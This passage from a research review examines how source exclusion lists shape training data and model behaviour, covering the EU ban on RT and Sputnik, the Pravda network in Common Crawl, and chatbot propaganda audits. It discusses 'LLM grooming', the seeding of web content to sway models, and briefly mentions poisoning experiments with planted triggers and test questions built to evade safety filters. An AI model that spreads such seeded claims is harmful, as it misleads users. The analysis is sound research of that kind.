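The June 2026 revision found neither the decay nor the increase among suppliers. It covers 677,780 tweets from 146,633 users, and a language model labelled each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. Caesmann and colleagues now define connected users as users who had interacted with the outlets, or with someone who had done so. The table shows the ban's estimated effect on different groups in the EU.

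| Outcome | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Pro-Russian tweets by connected users | −21.7% |
| Pro-Russian tweets by all users | −13.6% |
| All tweets about the war | −6.7% |
| Pro-Russian tweets by regular suppliers | −14.5% |
| Pro-Russian tweets that don't cite RT or Sputnik | −13.1% |

For a connected user, the drop amounts to about one fewer pro-Russian tweet every nine days. Regular suppliers, people who had posted pro-Russian material on at least four of the eight days before the ban, were the most likely to fill the gap left by the banned outlets, but they posted less.

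Only 356 users in the sample had cited the outlets directly, so nearly all of the overall decline came from tweets that never mentioned them. Caesmann and colleagues suggest that RT and Sputnik had supplied other people with stories and arguments. After the ban, the share of EU users' tweets that covered the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17%. Here d is negative, because similar material became rarer at unbanned sources.

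It isn't obvious why the two versions disagree. The draft used only English tweets, and 39% of its users lived in the EU, compared with about 60% in the revision. The team reports that scoring the new data by similarity to government accounts gives the same main results, so the labelling method is probably not the reason. The revision's results deserve more weight because its sample is better suited to a question about the EU and because they are based on counts of pro-Russian tweets instead of small shifts in average tone.

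When France is excluded, the effect on connected users shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. Mentions of the two outlets rose by about a third in the comparison countries, the UK and Switzerland. If the outlets had turned their attention there, the comparison would exaggerate the drop in the EU. That probably explains little of the drop, though, because the share of pro-Russian tweets in those two countries barely changed. The study also can't show what happened after two weeks or on other platforms.

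### Facebook groups and Telegram channels

Santos Okholm and colleagues followed 492 public Facebook groups in nine EU countries for three months before and after the ban. Most of the groups regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy sites, so their members were a likely audience for Russian propaganda.

Links to RT and Sputnik collapsed, even counting links to their known mirrors. The researchers also tracked 185 addresses of other pro-Russian outlets. A few of these, such as Donbass Insider, gained links, but they remained marginal and did not replace RT. This result agrees with the Twitter revision. The data cover a much longer period but include no comparison group outside the EU.

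The clearest hint of displacement comes from links to Telegram. Among the 50 Telegram channels that the Facebook groups linked to most, the number that were pro-Russian rose from 7 to 14 after the ban. The study's abstract says that links to alternative platforms such as Telegram also rose, but its results section says they did not.

The ban may not have caused the doubling. It came only six days after the invasion, so the "before" period was mostly peacetime. Channels about the war would probably have become more popular even without the ban. Pro-Russian channels also received fewer links each than the average channel. The researchers call the shift modest compared with the drop in links to the banned outlets.

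### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), the sites mostly mass-translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

A training-data list that included only the outlets named in the EU ban would miss the network completely. Deduplication would also miss many of its pages, because they are translations. A website list can still work once somebody knows about the network. For example, its editions about NATO and the United States share a parent domain, so one entry would exclude both.

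The Pravda network's influence can also reach a corpus through sources that builders trust. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council in Washington, and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported in 2025 that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda pages. A builder who banned the network but kept Wikipedia would keep any claims that editors had taken from those pages. But a citation doesn't prove that an article repeats a false claim, since an editor may cite propaganda to describe it.

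### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab published an audit of how much of this material Common Crawl had collected. Its researchers took page addresses from the English-language Pravda site's sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers, and searched for them in Common Crawl's index. They found only 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

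That is a huge increase, but the pages are still a tiny share of the archive. A monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it. They could matter much more on a narrow subject that few other sites cover. DFRLab writes that this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but it didn't test any model trained on those crawls.

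It did test an older one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They used a base model, which simply continues text, because the further training that turns a model into a chatbot makes memorised text harder to find. The results were mixed:

- Common Crawl had captured a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
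- It had captured nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them.
- For Glassbridge, a network of sites that distribute Chinese state media, the captures were mostly empty. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.
- Press releases on Glassbridge sites did not depend on JavaScript. The model almost exactly reproduced one from China's state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War.

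RT published the biolabs article ten months after the EU ban, so the ban didn't keep new RT articles out of the archive. The near-perfect continuation is strong evidence that the text was in Llama's training data, but Meta may have collected a copy from another site.

A failure to reproduce a page is weaker evidence. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama could have trained on Reliable Russian News without being able to reproduce it. Or Meta's filters may have removed the site, which would be a success for filtering. DFRLab can't tell which, because Meta hasn't published the training data.

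The audit also can't show that any model has learned from the Pravda network. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before Common Crawl had collected more than a handful of the English site's pages. DFRLab notes that a small number of documents can compromise a model, but the poisoning experiments it cites tested deliberately planted triggers, not ordinary news articles.

### Training data and live search

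Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, so propaganda can appear in an answer even if the model never saw it in training. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) distinguishes manipulating search results, which works without changing the model, from attacking training data.

A developer can use an exclusion list to block a website from live search as soon as someone identifies it, but text that a model has already learned is much harder to remove. DFRLab considers full retraining the only remedy. Most of the well-known tests of chatbots and Russian propaganda examine models that can search, so they are poor evidence about training data.

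### Why the chatbot audits disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with propaganda for them to absorb.

Alyukov and colleagues found much less. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support disinformation.

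Easier questions don't explain the gap. Only three of the 13 questions were about widely debunked stories. The other ten were harder, with five taken from NewsGuard and five about obscure claims from Pravda sites. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from those ten, the rate would have been below 7%. Alyukov and colleagues instead criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They also say that its questions were designed to evade safety filters and that it did not publish the full set. Their own 416 answers cover only a few subjects, because they came from 13 questions.

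Later audits also gave very different results, largely because they covered different things. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. One claim was that Ukraine used dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Miller, the study's lead author, gives the total as 3,000 answers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the propaganda or treated the group's reports as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

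*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested language models only on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. One question was whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, which GDI says never happened. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, but many of these answers attributed the claim to Russia or included a warning that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

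The largest test came in December 2026. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

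| Audit | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Claims from Pravda sites | Repeats the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | Supports the claim | 5% |
| Miller | Claims from a sanctioned fake charity | Serves the propaganda | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim | 70–71% |
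| GDI | The same | Presents the claim as true | about 20% and 34% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Agrees with the narrative | under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to how chatbots handle Kremlin narratives in general, because it is based on far more questions than any other. GDI's figures show how much worse chatbots do when few others have written about a claim. Both can be right, but neither is the rate to expect in everyday use, because few people ask about obscure Ukrainian villages.

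Some of the organisations have a stake in the answer. NewsGuard sells data about unreliable sites and false claims to technology companies. GDI compiles exclusion lists for advertisers and recommends exclusion lists in its brief. Greene and Shapiro argue for more support for auditing tools like theirs. Alyukov and colleagues declare no funding or competing interests. The developers object to some of the tests. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a retired model that was never part of the public version of ChatGPT, and Mistral said that the raw model tested lacked features of its finished product.

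### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage, explain their results better than grooming. When no trustworthy page answers a question, a search returns whatever other pages exist. Almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were to narrow questions about details mainstream media had not covered. If Russia had successfully groomed the models, the researchers would have expected such citations across all kinds of questions.

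But the two explanations are compatible, because seeding may be why a Pravda page exists even if a gap is why a chatbot ends up on it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that this one does, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately.

The evidence of intent is suggestive at best. DFRLab notes that the Pravda site's settings make it easy to crawl, and Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages from the fake human rights group let AI crawlers extract text without limits. But most websites also allow crawlers by default. Miller's stronger evidence is that the answers cited the group's material through 437 different links on a set of related sites, which can make one source look like many.

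*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so gaps in coverage don't fully explain why the assistants cited them. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of hostile sources, and openly Russian state media and institutions accounted for most of the rest.

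The researchers attribute these citations to how assistants choose sources, because the citations did not increase before the election. The assistants' answers were mostly factual, so the study measures exposure to state sources more than exposure to false claims. Still, it suggests that listing the Pravda network alone would barely change what Russian speakers see, while listing well-known state outlets could change it a lot.

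GDI tested a list by blocking its 191 sites from Claude's search results and comparing 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and only one with it. But Claude agreed with the contested claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it, a difference too small to be meaningful in this sample. The list may have failed to measurably change the answers because unlisted sites carried the same claims.

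### Whether the ban increased exposure

None of these audits compares chatbots with and without the EU ban. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to material from sanctioned outlets. The ban therefore often fails to reach chatbots, but this doesn't show that people see more of the material than they would have without the ban. Comparing answers inside and outside the EU might help isolate the ban's effect, but Alyukov and colleagues ran their tests in Manchester and Bern, which are both outside the EU.

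If the ban backfired in training data, it most plausibly did so through the Pravda network. If the network's backers built it to replace RT, and crawlers now collect more pages from it than they would have from RT, the ban could have increased the harm count in later corpora. There is little support for the idea that the network was built to replace RT. Its English site has been growing since 2023, a year or more after the ban, and it also has an edition about the United States, where the EU's ban doesn't apply. DFRLab didn't count how many RT pages Common Crawl collected before and after March 2022, so its audit can't show whether Pravda pages replaced them or added to them.

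## Does exclusion remove more harmless text than harmful text?

Most lists probably remove more harmless pages than harmful ones, but that alone doesn't mean they fail. If none of the removed text reappears elsewhere, the harmful share of the data rises only when the removed text was cleaner than the text that stayed, either overall or on one subject.

### Mistakes in source lists

Before building RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues tried the French blocklist on 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. They checked by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages and found that some were pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant part of the text it removed.

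Even a list with few mistakes can match many harmless pages, because some sites are much larger than others. If 100 of the list's roughly 4.6 million entries were mistakes, the error rate would be about one in 46,000. The average entry matched little more than one page, but the largest matched 79,000. Penedo and colleagues don't give the exact share of matched pages that came from wrongly listed sites, but 50 such sites with 20,000 pages each would account for a million pages, about a sixth of everything the list matched. Large sites may also be more likely to be listed by mistake. A platform where anyone can start a blog will host some pornography, and one complaint could be enough to list the whole platform.

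Because the errors are so concentrated, an afternoon or two of checking can fix most of the damage. Some would remain, since nobody checked the entries with fewer than 4,000 matches, and the true number of mistakes may be far above 100. Taking a blogging platform off the list also lets its pornographic blogs back into the data, unless another filter catches them.

Okazaki and colleagues knowingly accepted more mistakes in their Japanese corpus. They excluded a whole host if more than one page in 200 contained a listed phrase, so a host just over the limit lost nearly 200 clean pages for each page with a phrase. A single page with a phrase was enough to exclude a host with fewer than 200 pages. For names of dating sites, the limit was one page in 1,000, so a small local newspaper could be excluded because one article named a dating site.

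The pages had also passed an earlier filter that dropped any page on which listed expressions made up more than 5% of the characters. This had already removed many of the worst pages, so the host rule removed a cleaner mix than it would have from the raw crawl. The removed pages also include those from Wikipedia and 5ch, a large anonymous message board that the team excluded by name. The team doesn't report how many of the other pages were harmless.

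### What C4's word list removed

Researchers have studied source lists much less closely than filters that check the text itself, such as word lists. The results for word lists don't apply directly to source lists, which make mistakes about sites rather than vocabulary, but they show what kinds of harmless text a filter can remove.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without its list of banned words, which was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (under 8%), but these held 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list removes long texts more often, whatever they are about.

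The team used a program to sort 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The other 69% of documents may still include harmful text, because the list also targets hateful and obscene language, and a cluster of political documents may contain plenty of both.

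Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than documents that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 and found that 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. The other 78% and 64% were offensive or sexual, so most of the removals were what the list's makers intended. Because the sample was so small, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

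The list also removed documents in some dialects far more often than in others. A model estimated each document's dialect from its word use. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

After filtering, 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. The removal rate implies that the figure was about 0.11% before filtering, so the list made the dialect rarer, but most of its scarcity has other causes. Most web pages may be in standard English, or the model used to detect the dialect, which was trained on tweets, may miss it on web pages. The model may also count some swear words as signs of the dialect, which would exaggerate the gap in removal rates. Dodge and colleagues still advise against using word lists to build corpora, because the same word can be a slur from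 one speaker and friendly from another.

### Seven filters on the same pages

After surveying filtering methods, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran an experiment on five samples from an August 2024 web crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They searched the documents for the names of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and found about 128,000 mentions per sample. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they came from a Western or a post-colonial background, then applied seven filters to the documents.

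Of the seven filters, two are word lists, three are toxicity classifiers, and two are quality classifiers, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
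| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

C4's word list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men. But it removed so little overall that women's share of the mentions in the sample only fell from 21.5% to 21.2%.

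Part of the gender gap also comes from removals the filters were meant to make. Among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't common in the full sample. Other removals were plainly mistakes. One of the most common matches for C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's name, and one of the most common for HateBase was "married to".

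The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check flagged 2,155, but Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText did. Any count of the harmless text a filter removes therefore depends on which definition of harm is used.

The clearest rise in the share of harmful text came from the quality classifiers, which don't target harm. The classifier trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The number of flagged sentences fell by about 31%, but their share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter. If 4% of sentences had been harmful before, 5% would be afterwards, and refilling the corpus to its original size with the same mix would leave more harmful sentences than it started with. For the classifier trained on Wikipedia,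 the share rose by only about 6%.

These figures show that a filter can raise the share of harmful text in real web data by removing harmless text at a higher rate than harmful text, but they don't show that a filter aimed at harm does so. The flagged sentences also include false positives from all five harm filters, so some of the flagged sentences that the quality classifiers kept were harmless.

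### Whether the text that stays gets worse

With fewer mentions of a group, a model has less text to learn from about it. This loss of representation can happen without any change in the conditional harm rate, the hostile fraction of the remaining text about the group. Nobody seems to have measured how these filters affect that rate. Dodge and colleagues read the removed documents but not the ones that stayed, and Stranisci and Hardmeier don't give the harmful share of the remaining mentions for each group. Rerunning the same filter on the remaining text wouldn't measure the rate, because everything it would flag has already been removed.

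For documents that mention "gay", the answer probably depends on the type of harm. The rate of sexual or offensive text almost certainly fell, because about two-thirds of the removed documents were of that kind, and it's hard to believe that the share was higher among the documents that remained.

The list could have raised or lowered the share of documents that are hostile to gay people. It removes posts that contain slurs, which lowers that share. But it also removes pornography and articles on marriage law, most of which aren't hostile to gay people, and it keeps a sermon that condemns homosexuality in polite language. If the list removed enough text that isn't hostile, hostile documents would make up a larger share of the rest. Dodge and colleagues put both versions of C4 online, so someone could check by having people label a few hundred documents from each.

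A source list can shift this rate too, because websites write about groups differently. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Around "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% around "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. Word counts are a crude measure, since any report on a war will contain negative words. Still, dropping Al Jazeera would remove some of the text that treats the two groups most evenly, and would probably widen the gap slightly in the rest of the corpus.

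### Websites that exclude themselves

Publishers can also keep their own sites out of training data through robots.txt, a file on most websites that sets out what crawlers may fetch. It can give different rules to different crawlers, such as Common Crawl's CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot. Crawlers can ignore these rules, but one that follows them will skip the whole site if the owner asks.

The owners of these sites usually want to be paid for their text or to protect it from copying. The sites aren't excluded for being harmful, so they may well be better than average. If they are, excluding them raises the share of harmful text in the data even though none has been added.

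*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma corpora. It counted a site as restricted if the site completely shut out at least one of several AI developers or web archives. Restricted sites held about 1% of the tokens in these corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%.

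These totals overstate the loss for any one crawler. The largest sites in C4 blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their tokens, but Common Crawl's from only 13.3%.

Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect these requests to shift away from news, forums and social media and towards the websites of shops and organisations. It isn't obvious that this would make a corpus more harmful, because forums and social media contain a lot of abuse as well as useful discussion. The annotators also found explicit or hateful content on 1.1% of the largest sites and 0.6% of randomly chosen ones, so there is no sign that the large sites were cleaner.

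### Reputable sites and misinformation sites

The case for a harmful shift is stronger for misinformation. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

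News sites also opt out far more than other businesses. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that just under 60% of the 500 largest news sites block AI crawlers, compared with under 10% of the largest retailers.

More recent counts show the same contrast between news and the rest of the web. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 survey by the press standards body IPTC, found that about half of 504 publishers block no AI crawler. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covers the 10,000 most popular websites, 6,368 of which had a readable file.

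| Sites | Date | Block Common Crawl | Block GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Misinformation (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Publishers (IPTC) | 2026 | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| Popular websites (AnswerIndex) | November 2026 | 17.8% | 16.8% |

The samples differ, so the lower figure for publishers in 2026 doesn't show that blocking has declined, but its growth has probably slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites earlier research that found an initial surge of blocking, then slower growth, and a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers.

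Based on figures for May 2025, Common Crawl may fetch about 52 of every 100 reputable sites and 97 of every 100 misinformation sites. That would nearly double the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones without adding any misinformation sites. This rough estimate counts sites rather than pages, and a large newspaper publishes far more than a typical conspiracy site.

The gap may also be smaller than it appears from robots.txt files, because some sites block crawlers regardless of the rules in those files. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them. For an older name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. They didn't test Common Crawl's name this way. They also didn't examine any training data, so their results show which sites are open to crawlers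 but not what any model learned.

Some publishers now block every crawler they haven't approved. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the newspaper's owner, Dow Jones, switched to this approach in May 2026, and that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers do the same. The newspaper's list of more than 60 approved crawlers includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company. Any shift towards worse sources will therefore affect open corpora more than it affects companies that can pay for licences.

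Opting out may soon become easier. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) reports that publishers currently need a separate command for each crawler, but AI companies have promised to honour a single standard instruction. Publishers who had blocked only the best-known crawlers could then block many more with one line.

### What models lose when publishers opt out

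In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a trained model. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and made a second version without any site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. The second version had 8% fewer tokens. The mix of subjects and formats barely changed, except that the share of news, science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose.

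The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave 42.6%. These differences are too small to show that any version was better, since scores on one of the ten tests varied by more than five points between the models.

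The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on factual questions that rely on tables and lists, and on those containing claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on newspaper articles makes models less susceptible to such claims. That would be a harmful side effect of losing good sources, but the evidence comes from one pair of small models.

Blocking sites also weakened the model's medical knowledge. When the team added the blocked medical sites back late in a longer training run, the score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a second set of health and science questions rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back news sites or mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference.

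The losses were small overall, so the experiment gives little support to the fear that opt-outs are already ruining training data. But it doesn't settle how opt-outs affect misinformation. The educational corpus had already passed a quality filter that probably removed many conspiracy sites, and Fan and colleagues didn't count the false claims in either version.

### Copies of the missing text

The losses were small partly because much of the opted-out sites' text remained in the corpus. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of at least 50 words or word pieces with New York Times articles. Such documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the version without opted-out sites, a fall of only about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. The share of documents matching Medical Xpress, a health news site that itself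 republishes material, fell by just 9%.

If good articles survive as copies on other sites, excluding the original publisher does less to raise the share of bad text in the training data, but a publisher who wants its work left out doesn't fully get its wish. Exclusion still had some effect: the model trained without the opted-out sites reproduced slightly less of the newspaper's wording and slightly less of the information it had reported.

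Common Crawl follows a site's instructions at the time of each visit, so its archive still holds pages it collected before a publisher opted out. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that American publishers want those copies deleted. For now, a builder who uses every snapshot gets years of good journalism from before 2023 but much less from after it, while most misinformation sites remain open to crawlers. Any rise in the share of false claims should therefore be largest for recent events, where older articles can't make up for the missing ones.

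## How does a model behave when whole sources are left out of its training?

Leaving out a source can raise or lower a model's toxicity, probably depending on whether that source was cleaner than the rest of the training data. The closest thing to a direct test is a 2023 study in which researchers removed one kind of source at a time and trained a new model on what was left. Most of the changes were small. Later studies suggest that a model trained on little harmful text may be harder to make safe afterwards.

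### Removing one source at a time

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used the Pile, a public corpus made from 22 datasets. They sorted the datasets into nine kinds of source, then trained one model on the whole corpus and nine others, each with a different kind left out. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. All ten trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens, so more text from the remaining sources replaced whatever was left out. This has the same effect as removing a source and refilling the corpus in the proportions that remain.

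The team measured toxic output with three tests. The first two recorded how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, as Gehman and colleagues did with GPT-2. One used toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and the other used harmless ones. The third test used sentence templates about gender, race and religion, and recorded the average share of toxic continuations.

To measure how well the models recognised toxicity, the team trained each one further on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text, then tested how reliably it ranked toxic examples above harmless ones. They also tested the models on 27 sets of general questions.

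The table shows approximate percentage changes from the model trained on everything, averaged over the tests of each kind.

| Source left out | Share of the data | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
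| Legal | 9.0% | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Academic | 12.9% | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMed (biomedical) | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |

The share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation rose from 45.4% to 49.4% when Wikipedia was left out of training. It fell to 43.5% without books and to 42.1% without OpenWebText2.

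The "social" category contains film subtitles, European Parliament proceedings, e-mails from the bankrupt company Enron, technical support chats and comments from the technology site Hacker News. It doesn't include posts from Reddit or Twitter, so the result for this category is weak evidence about social media.

### Whether the source was cleaner than the rest

The results for Wikipedia and books fit the earlier arithmetic, in which removing a cleaner source raises the harmful share of what remains. Wikipedia articles contain about half as much profanity as the Pile does on average. Longpre and colleagues found substantially more toxic and sexual text in books.

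The size of the Wikipedia effect is harder to explain. Even if Wikipedia contained no toxic text, removing 2.1% of the data would raise the toxic share by only about 2% in relative terms, yet toxic continuations of harmless openings became nearly 9% more common. PubMed's medical papers presumably contain very little toxic text too, and they make up seven times as much of the data, but removing them barely changed the model's output. Perhaps a model learns more about continuing ordinary sentences politely from an encyclopedia than from medical papers, or the Wikipedia result may be mostly chance.

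Chance is a plausible explanation because the team trained each model only once. Two models trained on the same data can differ, and how much they would differ here is unknown. One clue is that the paper reports results for a model trained on an unfiltered version of C4 in two places, and the share of toxic continuations on the template test is 3.9% in one and 3.4% in the other. That difference alone would move the combined toxicity score by about 4 points, as much as removing Wikipedia did.

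The fall without OpenWebText2 has another possible explanation. The test's sentence openings came from the earlier OpenWebText, so a model trained on OpenWebText2 may have seen some of those sentences along with their toxic endings. Leaving the source out could therefore improve the test score more than it improves the model's behaviour elsewhere.

None of the nine categories is a typical target for an exclusion list either. The Pile's builders had already rejected some sources as too toxic or explicit. The experiment is more relevant to a list that removes good sites by mistake, or to publishers who opt out, than to a list that removes a hate forum.

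### Filtering by toxicity and by quality

Longpre and colleagues also tried filtering out individual documents instead of whole sources. On the Pile, dropping documents with a toxicity score above 0.9 removed 2.6% of the data and reduced toxic output by 9.2%. Leaving out books removed 6.9% of the data and reduced toxic output by 6.2%. The filter's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the Perspective API scored both the documents and the model's output.

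Further experiments of this kind started from a version of C4 made without its list of banned words. The quality filter in the table keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

| Removed from C4 | Share of the data | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 5.1% | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 24.2% | −35.0 | −1.8 |
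| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 39.2% | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Pages with a banned word | 21.4% | −25.6 | −1.8 |
| The least toxic pages | 7.8% | +15.6 | +1.4 |
| The lowest-quality pages | 9.4% | +7.3 | −0.1 |
| More of the low-quality pages | 26.7% | +11.1 | +1.2 |

Filters aimed at toxicity clearly reduced measured toxicity. The classifier did better than the word list. On the Pile, it reduced toxicity by nearly as much as the list did (26.7% against 28.0%) while removing a third less text.

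Removing the least toxic pages made the model more toxic. This result supports the rule about cleaner sources better than the Wikipedia result does, because the effect was larger and appeared on all three tests of toxic output.

The quality filter also made the model more toxic, although it wasn't designed to affect toxicity. This seems consistent with the previous section, where a similar filter raised the share of flagged sentences in a web crawl. But the increase may be smaller than it looks. Removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output, by 9.7%, which suggests that the comparison model happened to score low on toxicity. Compared with the other set of results for unfiltered C4, the four quality filters the team tried would have raised toxic output by about 3% to 6%, instead of 7% to 11%.

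Builders use quality filters to make models more capable, and the models in this experiment did answer questions slightly better when trained on filtered data. That benefit may disappear with enough computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that no existing filter is then likely to beat training directly on Common Crawl, though its experiments concern general performance, not toxicity.

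### Recognising what a model has rarely seen

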